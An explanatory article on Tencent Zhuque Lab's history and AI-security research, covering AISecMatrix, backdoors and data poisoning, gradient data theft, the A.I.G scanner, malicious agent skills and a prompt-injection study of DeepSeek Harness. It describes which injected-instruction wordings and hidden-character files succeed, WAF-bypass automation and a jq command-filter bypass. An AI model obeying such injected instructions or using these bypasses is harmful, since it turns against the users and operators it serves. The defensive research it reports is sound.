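# Tencent Zhuque Lab: its founding, its mission and its place among Tencent's security labs

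## What is Zhuque Lab and why was it founded?

Tencent Zhuque Lab (腾讯朱雀实验室) is a security research group inside Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging apps QQ and WeChat. Tencent's Security Platform Department, which protects the company's products, set it up in 2019. The lab initially worked on attacking real systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses, and on the security of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has focused mainly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and on AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as running code or opening files. It also publishes A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), an open-source platform for testing AI software, agents and models for security flaws.

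### The founding record

The founding date comes from two documents, both produced by the lab itself. In *Model Robustness Will Hurt Data Privacy?*, their slides for the 2021 Hack In The Box security conference, Gao, Tang and Huang introduced themselves as members of the lab and wrote that the Security Platform Department had founded it in 2019. *About Us*, Tencent Zhuque Lab's current web page about itself, gives the same year and parent department. Neither document is independent evidence, but the slides date from only two years after the founding.

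Neither document names a founder, gives a staff number or explains why the lab was founded. The reason has to be inferred from the mission the lab set itself and from the job of the department above it. Gao and colleagues describe the mission as "red teaming and AI security research".

Zhuque (朱雀) is the Vermilion Bird, one of four guardian creatures in Chinese myth and astronomy, and stands for the south, fire and summer. Another of the four, the black turtle-snake Xuanwu, shares its name with a second Tencent security group, Xuanwu Lab. Neither founding document explains the choice of the name Zhuque. The same two characters are read "Suzaku" in Japanese, which is probably why a picture caption in Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) credits "Suzaku Labs".

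### Why Tencent pays people to attack it

According to Gao and colleagues, the Security Platform Department had been part of Tencent for 16 years in 2021, so it dates from about 2005. It protects QQ, WeChat, Tencent's games and other major products. It works on account security, fraud, intrusion detection, mobile app security and scalping, in which people use software to grab scarce goods and resell them. AI security, the lab's second line of work, was already among its parent department's duties.

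Tencent says on its English-language security site that it protects more than a billion people. In a talk in November of the lab's founding year, Nie Liquan, a security strategist in the department, described a defence system called Tianmu that covered more than 300 Tencent business lines and 150 data-centre rooms, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2019). He presented it as an answer to security staff's common complaints about too many false alarms and too many alarms overall.

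A company with defences on that scale still cannot tell from its alarms what they have missed. This is the main argument for a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Zhang Donghui, who ran such exercises at Tencent's rival Alibaba, made this argument in *如何做好网络安全红蓝对抗* (Zhang, 2016), a slide deck on how to run them well. Zhang summed it up as "以攻促防", using attack to improve defence, and added that a company should measure its security by extensive practice in attack and defence, not by self-congratulation. Tencent Zhuque Lab has since described its own role in much the same way, as identifying key risks before attackers do so that the company's businesses can strengthen their defences.

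Tencent also uses its security site to invite outsiders who are "passionate about ethical hacking" to look for flaws, and it offers them rewards. An outsider who finds a flaw will usually report it and stop there. Employees, with permission, can go on to investigate what the flaw gives access to, then work with the engineers who have to fix it.

Such a team finds only the routes it thinks to try, so an exercise that turns up nothing does not prove a system safe. Its findings are also of little use if nobody acts on them. Diogenes and Ozkaya (2025), who trace the practice to military simulations around the First World War, recount in *Cybersecurity* how the American Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell demonstrated in 1932 that an attack on Pearl Harbor could succeed. Japan attacked the base with similar tactics nine years later.

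The Chinese security company QiAnXin's guide to organising attack-and-defence exercises, *实战攻防演习之紫队视角下的实战攻防演习组织* (2019), describes how the national exercises run by the Chinese authorities grew from a few participating organisations in 2016 to more than a hundred in 2019. By 2018 the attacking teams were moving towards precisely targeted attacks and attacks through suppliers. Chinese companies therefore had a growing reason to employ skilled attackers themselves. It is not known whether this influenced Tencent.

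### The vocabulary of attack

Chinese and English speakers use opposite colours for the two sides of a security exercise. In English, the red team attacks and the blue team defends, as CrowdStrike's *Red Team vs Blue Team Defined* explains. In Chinese, the attackers are usually called the Blue Army (蓝军). Sangfor, another Chinese security firm, calls its advanced-threat research team the "Security Blue Army" in its 2021 report on advanced attacks, *深信服APT攻防趋势半年洞察*.

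The lab's English pages translate the name of one automated system in three different ways. The system uses several AI agents to find vulnerabilities and run attack exercises. "Blue Team Bot" and "Blue Army Bot" both appear in the lab's 2026 article, while "Red Teaming Bot" appears in a summary of the same work on the page for the lab's *Vghost*. "Blue Army Bot" is the literal translation and "Red Teaming Bot" is the idiomatic one. "Blue Team Bot" is misleading because an English-speaking security engineer would take it for a defensive tool.

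Tencent also has a team called Tencent Blue Army (腾讯蓝军, or Tencent Force in English), which takes part in exercises inside and outside the company and hunts for vulnerabilities. Zhuque Lab's two accounts of its founding do not mention this team, so it is unclear whether the lab grew out of it, works beside it or shares staff with it. In the 2026 article, the lab writes that its bot has reduced the manual work of "Blue Team experts" in exercises on Tencent's business systems, but does not say which team those experts belong to.

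Some red teams imitate an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled attacker who stays hidden in a target's network for a long time. *Attack Weapons in A2PT and APT To Be Incidents*, a presentation by the Chinese security company Antiy, traces the term to the US Air Force in about 2005 or 2006. In the early cases, emails written to deceive particular people installed hidden programs that stole sensitive information. Later attackers hid more carefully. According to Sangfor, the SolarWinds attackers, who reached their victims through a software supplier, used malicious code with a legitimate digital signature, strict checks on the computer where the code had landed, and disguised text inside the program.

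APT simulation means rehearsing an intrusion of this kind from start to finish, sometimes modelled on a real group. *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* (Korban, Miller and colleagues, 2017), written at MITRE, an American research organisation, is a plan for simulating a group labelled APT3. Red teaming also covers much simpler work, such as testing one website for a week. Zhuque Lab's 2021 mission statement refers to "red teaming" but not to APTs, so the broader term is the safer description of its aim.

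A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it, so they have had no days to fix it. Tencent Zhuque Lab found one in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents that let agents use a small text-processing tool called jq. OpenClaw's developers had blocked the command "env", which prints a server's settings, including passwords and access keys, but had overlooked "$ENV", an object built into jq that gives access to the same settings. According to the lab, an attacker could use it to read the keys and then break in further. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged the report and fixed the flaw.

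A CVE is an entry in the public international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and its number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Tencent Zhuque Lab's list of its disclosed vulnerabilities includes CVE-2026-97612, a high-severity flaw dated 25 September 2026 that let part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, read and write memory outside its proper bounds. The entry also shows which versions of Linux are affected, so administrators can decide whether to update. A flaw can begin as a zero-day and receive a CVE number after its finder reports it, but some never get one. In the lab's article, the OpenClaw flaw has an identifier from GitHub, a code-hosting site that keeps its own catalogue.

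### Two lines of work in one group

Tencent has not explained why it put red teaming and AI research into one lab. The two do not obviously belong together, since red teaming involves breaking into networks and AI research in 2019 was largely statistics and image recognition. But the 2021 slides contain most of a case for combining them. Gao and colleagues use the slides to divide the security problems of AI into flaws in the software that AI runs on, new attacks aimed at the AI itself, and the abuse of AI by attackers.

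The AI flaws most familiar to a red team are those in software, because the large packages developers use to build models contain the same kinds of error as any other program. Gao and colleagues counted CVEs in four of these packages and found 37 for Google's TensorFlow, three for OpenVINO and one each for PyTorch and MxNet. TensorFlow's count may be higher only because researchers searched it harder. Some of those researchers worked at Tencent. The company's security site has a table of vulnerabilities going back to 2009, which includes six TensorFlow flaws dated 1 June 2018, the year before the lab was founded. People at Tencent were therefore already looking for flaws in AI software, but the table credits individuals rather than departments, so it does not show whether any of them later joined the lab.

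A red team would recognise the aims of the new attacks, sabotage and theft, from ordinary hacking, but a network specialist would need help with the methods from someone who understands how models learn. An attacker can slip bad examples into a model's training data, or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. An attacker can also send a model many questions and use the answers to build a copy.

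The lab's work on AI abuse is relevant to the department's daily business of handling accounts, fraud and scalping. Gao and colleagues give two examples of such abuse: deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of people, and programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

AI can also help the red team, and the slides have an example from work presented in 2020. Many websites sit behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests that look like attacks. To get past it, a human tester sends an attack, sees whether the firewall blocks it, changes something and tries again, until the pattern of refusals reveals the firewall's rules. The lab's researchers automated this process. They first trained a model on attack requests to capture some of what an experienced tester knows. They then used a technique called attention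 to find the part of a request that had affected the firewall's decision. Finally, a recommendation model, like those online shops use to suggest products, ranked the characters that might replace that part. Gao and colleagues report that the method needs little human effort and works on a large scale, though their slides give no success rate. Building such a tool requires knowing both how firewalls fail and how to train a model, which is probably the best single argument for keeping security and AI specialists together.

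The 2021 talk is not a perfect fit. It was mainly about recovering private training data from the numbers a model produces while it learns, which is closer to academic machine learning than to breaking into a company's network.

### AI security and alignment

The lab works on AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attackers. *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020), a framework from a Chinese state research institute written with Tencent's help, locates the risks in AI infrastructure, in design and development, and in how people use AI. Alignment is a separate question about whether an AI system pursues the aims it should, even when nobody is attacking it.

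Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. If it did so because someone had hidden an instruction in a web page it was reading, this is a security failure called prompt injection. If it had been asked to free disk space and deleted the files because that was the quickest way, there was no attacker and the problem is one of alignment. Better filters and tighter permissions may stop the injected instruction. Permissions would also limit the damage in the second case, but they would not change how the agent chooses to do its job.

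Tencent Zhuque Lab found a security flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. An assistant in Langflow ran code written by a language model as part of checking it, so any logged-in user who could influence what the model wrote could run their own commands on the server. The flaw was in the program around the model, so changing the model's aims would not have fixed it.

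## What did the lab study before large language models?

Before it turned to large language models in 2023, the lab worked largely on image and speech recognition models. Its two best-documented works from those years are AISecMatrix, a table of attacks on AI systems that Tencent published in 2020, and an experiment presented in 2021. The experiment tested whether adversarial training, a defence recommended in AISecMatrix, makes it easier to steal a model's training data.

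### A table of attacks on AI

The matrix takes its layout from ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by MITRE. ATT&CK records what intruders have actually done in computer networks, as Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025) explains, and sorts their methods by aim, such as gathering information about a target. *AISecMatrix* also lists methods from the attacker's point of view, but it groups them by stage of an AI system, from its software and hardware through its data, training and deployment to its use. Developers can therefore look up the stage they are working on without first learning how an intruder plans a break-in.

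The table also grades attacks by maturity as "well-established", "research-in-progress" or "potential threat", according to BestHub's *What's Inside Tencent's AI Security Attack Matrix?*, an undated summary of Tencent's launch article. BestHub adds that the team collected thousands of papers and real incidents and spent six months refining the result. The grades can help a company decide what to prepare for first, since the list mixes everyday break-ins with attacks known only from laboratories.

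One of the environment entries describes an incident from June 2020, when Microsoft's cloud security team warned that attackers had used Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on groups of servers, to install programs that mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Some users had exposed Kubeflow's control panel to the internet by changing a default setting for convenience. The contributors advise developers to learn how such systems normally work and how to defend them. They also refer readers to Microsoft's April 2020 threat matrix for Kubernetes, the software on which Kubeflow runs.

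At the data stage, an attacker can poison the training data so that the model does well in ordinary tests but misjudges a picture the attacker chose. The contributors cite research in which attackers who did not know the model's internal settings succeeded half the time after poisoning 1% of the data. Poisoned pictures can look normal and carry correct labels, so a person checking them may notice nothing. Suggested defences include distrusting data from unknown sources and using a program to look for abnormal samples before training.

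One threat at the training stage comes from the organisation coordinating it. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to many participants. Each participant uses private data to work out how the model should change, and returns only that correction, known as a gradient. The server never receives the data, but can sometimes reconstruct it from the gradient. The contributors suggest that participants calculate each gradient from a larger batch of examples and add random noise before sending it.

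Attackers can alter a finished model by editing its file. In research that the contributors cite, flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million cut one image classifier's accuracy from 70% to 0.1%. Attackers can also hide commands in a model file that run when somebody loads it. The contributors advise users to load files only from sources they trust, but they have no specific remedy for altered parameters and say research on the problem is at an early stage.

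Once a model is in use, an attacker can send it adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make it answer wrongly. In one experiment, black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. An attacker with no inside knowledge of a face-comparison model usually needs thousands of queries to find a change that people will not see. Limiting how often a user can query a model is therefore one suggested defense. Another is adversarial training, which means training the model on such altered inputs.

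The remaining entries cover the results of a successful attack, such as wrong answers and leaked information, and the theft of a model's structure. For example, an attacker on the same machine as a model can deduce the model's structure by watching how it uses the cache, a small, fast store of data. The contributors knew of no mature defence.

The matrix is broad, but its evidence is uneven. The Kubeflow incident was an ordinary configuration mistake, while most of the entries on attacks specific to AI are based on academic papers. The matrix therefore gives much more information about what attackers could do than about how often they do it.

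### Contributors and release date

*AISecMatrix* lists six contributors from Zhuque Lab, mostly by account names such as "vikingli" and "jifengzhu", and six from Tencent AI Lab, by full name. Tencent AI Lab is the company's general AI research group, founded in Shenzhen in April 2016. *AISecMatrix* also shows the logos of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data at the end, but names no contributors from either.

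Nobody has published a breakdown of who wrote what, but judging by the references, AI Lab probably supplied much of the material on attacks against learning itself. The classification of defences against backdoors comes from a 2020 survey whose first two authors, Y. Li and B. Wu, appear to be the AI Lab contributors Yiming Li and Baoyuan Wu.

The material on model files draws more on security work. It cites a talk on building backdoors by taking model files apart, given at the 2020 XFocus Information Security Conference (XCon) by a researcher who uses the name nEINEI. Wei and colleagues credit Tencent with first demonstrating a backdoor made directly from a model file, at XCon in 2020, and are probably referring to this work. In the speaker's biography for a later talk, nEINEI also claims to have led the matrix to completion in 2020. The name is not on the contributor list, but nEINEI could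 be one of the people listed by account name.

The exact release date is unclear. The repository doesn't list one, but the newest preprint in its references dates from August 2020. Together with nEINEI's account, this suggests a release between August and December 2020, assuming the contributors added no references after the launch.

### Was it the first?

On its current website, Tencent Zhuque Lab calls the matrix "the world's first systematic AI security threat framework". The launch article and nEINEI's biography describe it more modestly as the "industry's first". All these claims come from Tencent or from someone who worked on the matrix.

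The obvious rival is the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released on 22 October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. It too follows ATT&CK, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new system. Of 28 businesses that Microsoft had surveyed, 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. Microsoft called the matrix "a first attempt at collecting known adversary techniques against ML Systems", which implies that Tencent had not made one earlier.

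Tencent may have published first, but only by weeks. A draft of the rival project, preserved in a copy of its repository as *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), is dated 29 September 2020. The American work was therefore well advanced by then, though it may not yet have been public. The order of the two releases is uncertain because there is no firm date for Tencent's launch.

The claim also depends on what counts as a framework. Microsoft had already released a taxonomy of machine learning failures, written with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In December 2020 Wei and colleagues, writing with Tencent's participation, stated that nobody had yet proposed an AI security framework. They meant a guide to a company's goals, capabilities, technology and management, so a list of attacks might not have qualified. Still, the statement seems at odds with "the world's first". One of the drafters was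 Tang Mengyun (唐梦云), probably the same Mengyun Tang who spoke for Zhuque Lab in 2021.

Tencent's matrix appears to have been one of two ATT&CK-style tables for AI released in the second half of 2020. Tencent included attacks that were only potential threats, whereas Microsoft and MITRE started theirs with vulnerabilities and attackers' methods that they had checked against machine-learning systems in commercial use.

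MITRE developed the joint matrix into ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, and released it under that name in 2021. According to Trend Micro, ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on demonstrations by AI red teams. MITRE continued to revise it; the entry for reconnaissance, for example, dates from January 2022 and was changed in April 2025. *AISecMatrix* describes an "ongoing project", but none of its references is later than 2020.

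### The experiment on robustness and privacy

On 27 May 2021, at the Hack In The Box conference, the lab presented work by Gao and colleagues testing whether a model made robust by adversarial training reveals more of its training data. A model is robust if small changes to its input do not cause it to make mistakes, and adversarial training is one of the most promising ways to achieve this.

An attacker can make a simple adversarial example with one formula:

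x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and J the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The term ∇ₓJ is a gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each pixel changes. Taking only its sign moves every pixel one small step, of size ε, in the direction that makes the model more wrong. (The slides leave out ε, which the usual formula includes.)

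Adversarial training builds this attack into the learning process:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ′), yᵢ), where ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The inner maximization searches within a distance ε of each training image xᵢ for the altered version xᵢ′ that gives the highest loss ℓ. The outer minimization adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the average of these highest losses over all N images as far as possible. The subscript p indicates how distance is measured. In this experiment, no pixel could change by more than ε.

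The researchers used the weakness in federated learning that the matrix had listed the year before to steal data. The attacker has the model and a gradient calculated from a hidden image. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, calculates the gradient it would produce, and changes the image to bring that gradient closer to the real one. After enough rounds, the image may come to resemble the hidden one. This is the reverse of ordinary training, because the attacker changes the data and keeps the model fixed.

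Gao and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on four networks. They trained PreActResNet18, ResNet18 and WideResNet34-10 on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, and SmallCNN on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. During adversarial training, the attack altered each photograph in 10 small steps and each digit in 40. It could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range in the photographs and 0.3 in the digits.

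The main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares a reconstruction with the original:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest value a pixel can have, and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. The result is in decibels, and a higher figure means a closer copy. A gain of 10 decibels means the average squared error is a tenth as large.

Adversarial training raised the figure sharply in every network, from 1.47 to 15.78 for PreActResNet18, from 5.02 to 11.72 for ResNet18, from 0.53 to 13.58 for WideResNet34-10 and from 4.83 to 14.11 for SmallCNN. The stolen images were still rough, since an ordinary compressed photograph usually scores above 30. The researchers repeated the comparison at different stages of training and concluded that the effect was not due to chance.

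The pattern broke when they varied the strength of the training. A larger ε means that the model has to withstand larger changes.

| PreActResNet18: ε | PSNR | SmallCNN: ε | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1.47 | 0 (ordinary training) | 4.83 |
| 4/255 | 14.56 | 0.15 | 5.49 |
| 8/255 | 15.78 | 0.30 | 11.04 |
| 16/255 | 16.43 | 0.60 | 18.53 |
| 32/255 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 7.35 |

At the strongest setting, the copy stolen from PreActResNet18 was slightly worse than the one from the ordinary model. SmallCNN's figure also fell steeply, though it stayed above its starting point. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the relation was "not a simple positive or negative correlation", but concluded without qualification on their closing slide that "model robustness will hurt data privacy". Their numbers support only the narrower claim that moderate adversarial training made these four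 networks leak more through their gradients.

The fall has at least two possible explanations. Very strong training might protect the data, or it might have stopped the network from learning anything useful. The slides give no accuracy figures for these settings, so a reader cannot choose between them. A second measure, which compares the features the network extracts from each image instead of the pixels, makes the fall harder to interpret. For PreActResNet18, the features matched almost as closely at 32/255 as at 16/255, even though the PSNR had collapsed.

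SmallCNN at ε = 0.30 scores 14.11 in the first comparison and 11.04 in the second, with the same step size and no explanation for the difference. This does not overturn the result, but it suggests that readers should not make much of a few decibels. The listed settings also omit the number of images behind each gradient, which matters in practice because the matrix recommends larger batches as a defence against this attack.

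In the talk's abstract, Gao and colleagues claimed to be the first to investigate robustness and privacy together, but others had done so earlier. In 2019 Song and colleagues found that adversarial training makes it easier to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data, as *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) recounts. That reveals less than a copied image but can still do harm, for example if the training data came from a hospital's patients. Gao and colleagues also claimed, more carefully, to be the first to propose a trade-off based on leakage through gradients, and Song's finding does not contradict this claim. The 2022 paper also examined the leak in federated learning, the setting that had worried the lab, and its results support the general concern.

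The lab proposed three possible defences: homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data; a mixture of ordinary and adversarial training; and differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single example. The slides contain no test of any of them. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) had already reported a trade-off between differential privacy and a network's robustness. A developer who adds noise to repair the leak could therefore lose some of the protection that adversarial training was meant to provide.

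### Other talks and a book

The 2021 slides also give dates for several smaller projects. Mengyun Tang and colleagues spoke at CanSecWest, a security conference in Canada, about adversarial images in 2019 and deepfakes in 2021. Keyun Luo and colleagues presented the method for learning a web firewall's rules at the Chinese conference FreeBuf CIS in 2020. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues briefly describe programs that hide one picture inside another, restore pixelated text and piece together shredded documents.

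Tencent Zhuque Lab has also written a book, *AI Security: Technology and Practice*, which its website lists without a publication date.

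## How did the lab turn to large language models after 2023?

The lab moved to large language models in stages. In 2023 it began work on the Blue Army Bot, which uses AI agents to look for vulnerabilities. In 2024 it reported flaws in the software that runs AI models, and in 2025 it released A.I.G. In 2026 it has published mainly on the security of AI agents.

### From AI software to AI agents

In 2021 Tencent Zhuque Lab's mission was "red teaming and AI security research". The lab now describes its focus as "practical offense-and-defense and cutting-edge research in AI security" and names four areas: the security of large language models, the security of AI agents, the use of AI in security work, and the detection of AI-generated content. AI has grown from half of the mission to nearly all of it. The lab now uses red teaming mostly to study AI, though the Blue Army Bot still attacks ordinary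 business systems.

Many of the vulnerabilities Tencent Zhuque Lab lists for 2024 are in software from the chip maker NVIDIA. They include high-severity flaws in Triton, a server for running models, and ChatRTX, a chatbot for personal computers. Four more are in the CUDA Toolkit, which developers use to write programs for NVIDIA's chips. The lab rates three of these low and one medium, and they mainly caused a tool to crash. The list also includes a critical flaw in the part of PyTorch that lets several computers work together. The lab also kept examining ordinary software, and its list includes flaws in Tornado and Beego, two frameworks for building websites.

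Between 2024 and 2025 the lab audited AI software widely used on internal networks, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *[Open Source] A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill SKILL* (2026). Almost every mainstream tool had serious problems, mostly familiar ones such as services that anyone could use without logging in. One flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. In 2024 the lab also found that repeated special characters could make a model reveal personal information from its training data. This attack needed only a prompt, without the access to a model's gradients that the 2021 experiment on stealing training data had required.

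The lab also warned people who run DeepSeek's language models on their own computers that popular tools for doing so had security flaws. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *All Articles* dates the warning 18 February 2026. The original date is unconfirmed, but the warning is probably a year older, because DeepSeek's R1 model started a rush to run its models locally in early 2025. The lab's summary of the warning also calls AI-Infra-Guard a "toolkit", whereas by September 2025 the lab was calling it a platform. If the warning dates from February 2025, AI-Infra-Guard was already public by then.

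In September 2025, Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* presented A.I.G as a platform with three parts: a scan for known flaws in AI software, a test of models' resistance to misuse, and a scan of servers that give agents tools. Three weeks later, the lab reported more than 4,000 problems in thousands of these servers. In March 2026, it added a scanner for agents and another for OpenClaw, an agent framework.

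### What A.I.G tests

Tencent's *A.I.G*, the guide in the project's repository, credits Yong Yang, head of the Security Platform Department, with starting the project and names Xing Zheng as head of Zhuque Lab. The platform is free and has five main tests.

| Test | What the user supplies | What it checks | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | The network address of a running service | Whether the software has known flaws or exposes private settings | The software and version, matching flaws, their severity and how to fix them |
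| Tool servers | Source code or the address of a live server | Unsafe code and tool descriptions that could mislead a model | Each flaw, with evidence and advice |
| Skills | A package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability | Whether the package does what it claims | A verdict of normal, suspicious or malicious, with the files concerned |
| Agents | A connection to a working agent | Whether a conversation can make it leak data, misuse tools, obey hidden instructions or exceed a user's rights | The messages that exposed each flaw, and the number sent |
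| Jailbreaks | A connection to a language model | How often it answers harmful requests that it should refuse | Success rates, the successful requests and an overall score |

The scan of AI software sends web requests to a service and compares details of the replies, such as the page title and icon, with stored fingerprints. Once it has identified the program and its version, it looks for matching flaws in its database. Tencent's release notes of 26 August, *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026), put the number of known flaws in the database at more than 2,000, up from more than 1,600 in the June guide. The guide also claims that the scan covers over 100 AI components. The project's technical report, *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), counts 75 components and 107 fingerprint rules, so the guide's figure may be a count of fingerprints.

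This kind of scan is fast and repeatable, but it can find only flaws that are already catalogued. It will miss a zero-day, a mistake in a company's own code, or an agent that reveals secrets when a user asks in the right way. A match does not prove that a system is vulnerable, because suppliers sometimes repair an old version of a program without changing its main version number. When A.I.G cannot read the version, it reports every flaw listed for that program, because Yang and colleagues preferred extra warnings to missed flaws.

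A.I.G uses language models to look for problems that have no fixed signature. For example, it checks tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an AI application find and call outside tools. Each tool comes with a description that the application's model reads and tends to treat as reliable, so a dishonest author can hide instructions in it. If A.I.G has the server's source code, its own model follows data through the program to see whether an attacker could reach a dangerous operation. If A.I.G has only a live server, its model reads the descriptions, calls the tools and evaluates their replies. According to Yang and colleagues, an AI auditor's main weakness is reporting too much, so they tell the model what to leave out and have it review its findings in a separate step.

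The agent test works through conversation alone. It starts with mild requests and tries stronger ones only if the agent refuses, which saves money because every message to a hosted agent has a cost. Where possible, it plants a harmless marker and checks whether it appears in the reply, so the test does not need another model to judge the reply.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. A.I.G's jailbreak test draws on 16 collections with about 7,200 harmful requests, rewrites them in many ways and uses a second model to judge the answers. The test is the part of A.I.G closest to alignment, but it measures only how well a model's refusal training holds up under attack.

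Version 4.0 of A.I.G itself leaked information to remote attackers, according to *CVE-2026-5585* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. The developers had probably fixed the leak on 25 March, when they hid access tokens in task details, a change listed in Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.1* (2026). The June guide warns users to keep the platform off public networks because it has no login system.

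### The scan of 50,000 skills

Skills spread through online marketplaces, much like browser extensions. The largest open-source marketplace is OpenClaw's ClawHub. In early 2026, attackers placed 1,184 malicious skills there, and users installed them about 247,000 times. ClawHub removed them and began checking new skills. In April, the lab used A.I.G to scan the whole marketplace and reported the results in *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

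The lab found 27,818 skills that requested network access, which it gives as 74.6% of the total. Many could also read files, and a skill with both permissions can send private data elsewhere. The skills contained 246,378 web addresses across 29,196 domains. The top 20 publishers had released 5,422 skills, or 12.9%, and one account had published 955 in three months, probably with a template.

These figures show how much access an attacker could exploit, but not how many skills are malicious, since a legitimate weather skill needs the internet and a legitimate document skill needs to read files. The percentages also do not match the headline. If 27,818 skills are 74.6% of the total, the total is about 37,000, but if 5,422 are 12.9%, it is about 42,000. The lab may have left out skills with missing data, but it does not explain the difference.

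The strongest evidence is a skill that had passed ClawHub's checks. It was presented as a tool for restoring data, but it could fetch instructions from a remote server and run them. Each step looked reasonable alone, but A.I.G marked the skill as high-risk because of the combination. The remote server no longer worked, so the lab simulated it to demonstrate the attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same general problem. Between February and May 2026, it identified five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, two of which installed programs that steal information from Macs.

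The lab advises users to be wary of authors with more than 200 skills, to check that a skill's permissions match its purpose, and to look for unfamiliar web addresses in its files. It also recommends removing rarely needed skills, starting with those that come from unknown authors and have wide access to the computer.

In June the lab and Professor Wu Baoyuan's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released SkillTrustBench, a test for skill scanners. Wu is probably the Baoyuan Wu who contributed to AISecMatrix. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) describes how the researchers drew 5,520 cases from 62,652 real skills and added attacks to some of them. The researchers also included harmless skills that look suspicious, because a scanner that flags everything would otherwise score well.

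The researchers ran A.I.G's skill scanner with nine language models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it caught 99.7% of the bad skills and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the safe ones. With GPT 5.5 it caught 99.0% but wrongly flagged 18.7%, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it caught 96.4% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. A marketplace checking thousands of skills might reasonably choose Gemini, since users learn to ignore a scanner that often raises false alarms. The scanner's developers measured these rates themselves, on a test they helped build.

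Despite the high scores, A.I.G's skill scanner also had a basic gap. In September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026) disclosed that the scanner skipped compiled Python files, so an attacker could hide harmful code in them beside harmless source code. Three months earlier, the lab had listed not examining compiled code as a weakness of existing scanners.

### Prompt injection in DeepSeek Harness

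The lab's largest published test of a single agent system measured prompt injection in DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent framework that its developers still call a preview. *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) describes 14,560 runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. In each run, the agent received an ordinary task, such as summarising a web page, along with outside material containing an attacker's instruction.

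The researchers used 16 kinds of material, including web pages, emails, spreadsheets and skills. They presented each as plain text and as a real file, and combined it with 35 attack goals and 13 ways of wording the instruction. In 32 of the goals, the agent had to take a sensitive action, such as sending an email or moving money. In the other three, it only had to write a particular reply. The tools for sensitive actions were simulated and only recorded what the agent tried to do.

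The attacker succeeded completely in 5.6% of runs when scored by fixed rules and in 5.3% when scored by a language model. The agent tried to use a sensitive tool in 4.4% of runs. By the language model's scoring, attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time when the agent only had to write something, but 2.5% of the time when it had to act. The three writing goals made up less than a tenth of the runs but produced more than half of the complete successes. The 2.5% rate is a better guide to the risk of real damage, though it is still high for an agent that reads thousands of documents.

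An instruction's success depended on its wording and format. A plain instruction in text succeeded about 5.5% of the time, but one that posed as the remaining step of a finished task succeeded about 17%. By the fixed rules, instructions in hidden characters never worked as plain text, but worked in 25.5% of runs when the agent opened them in a file. A developer who tests an agent only by typing into a chat window would miss this risk. Skills were risky in both forms, with success rates of 14.3% as text and 16.0% as files.

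Tencent Zhuque Lab recommends that developers label outside content by source, keep the record of a task's progress where that content cannot change it, and require separate approval before a sensitive action. DeepSeek Harness already has a suitable control, a guard that can refuse a tool call and that later steps cannot overrule. Developers should also review skills and plug-ins as carefully as other code. The lab ran the test without extra protection, so its results do not show how well these measures work. The test also covered only one model in one preview version, and other agents may do better or worse.

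### The Blue Army Bot

The bot looks for flaws that are not yet in any scanner's database. In April 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab announced that it had found 33 zero-days, 17 of them critical or high-risk. Eighteen were in OpenClaw, ten of them high-risk, and others were in Langflow and the Linux kernel. The lab had reported all 33 to the affected projects, and OpenClaw had fixed its 18.

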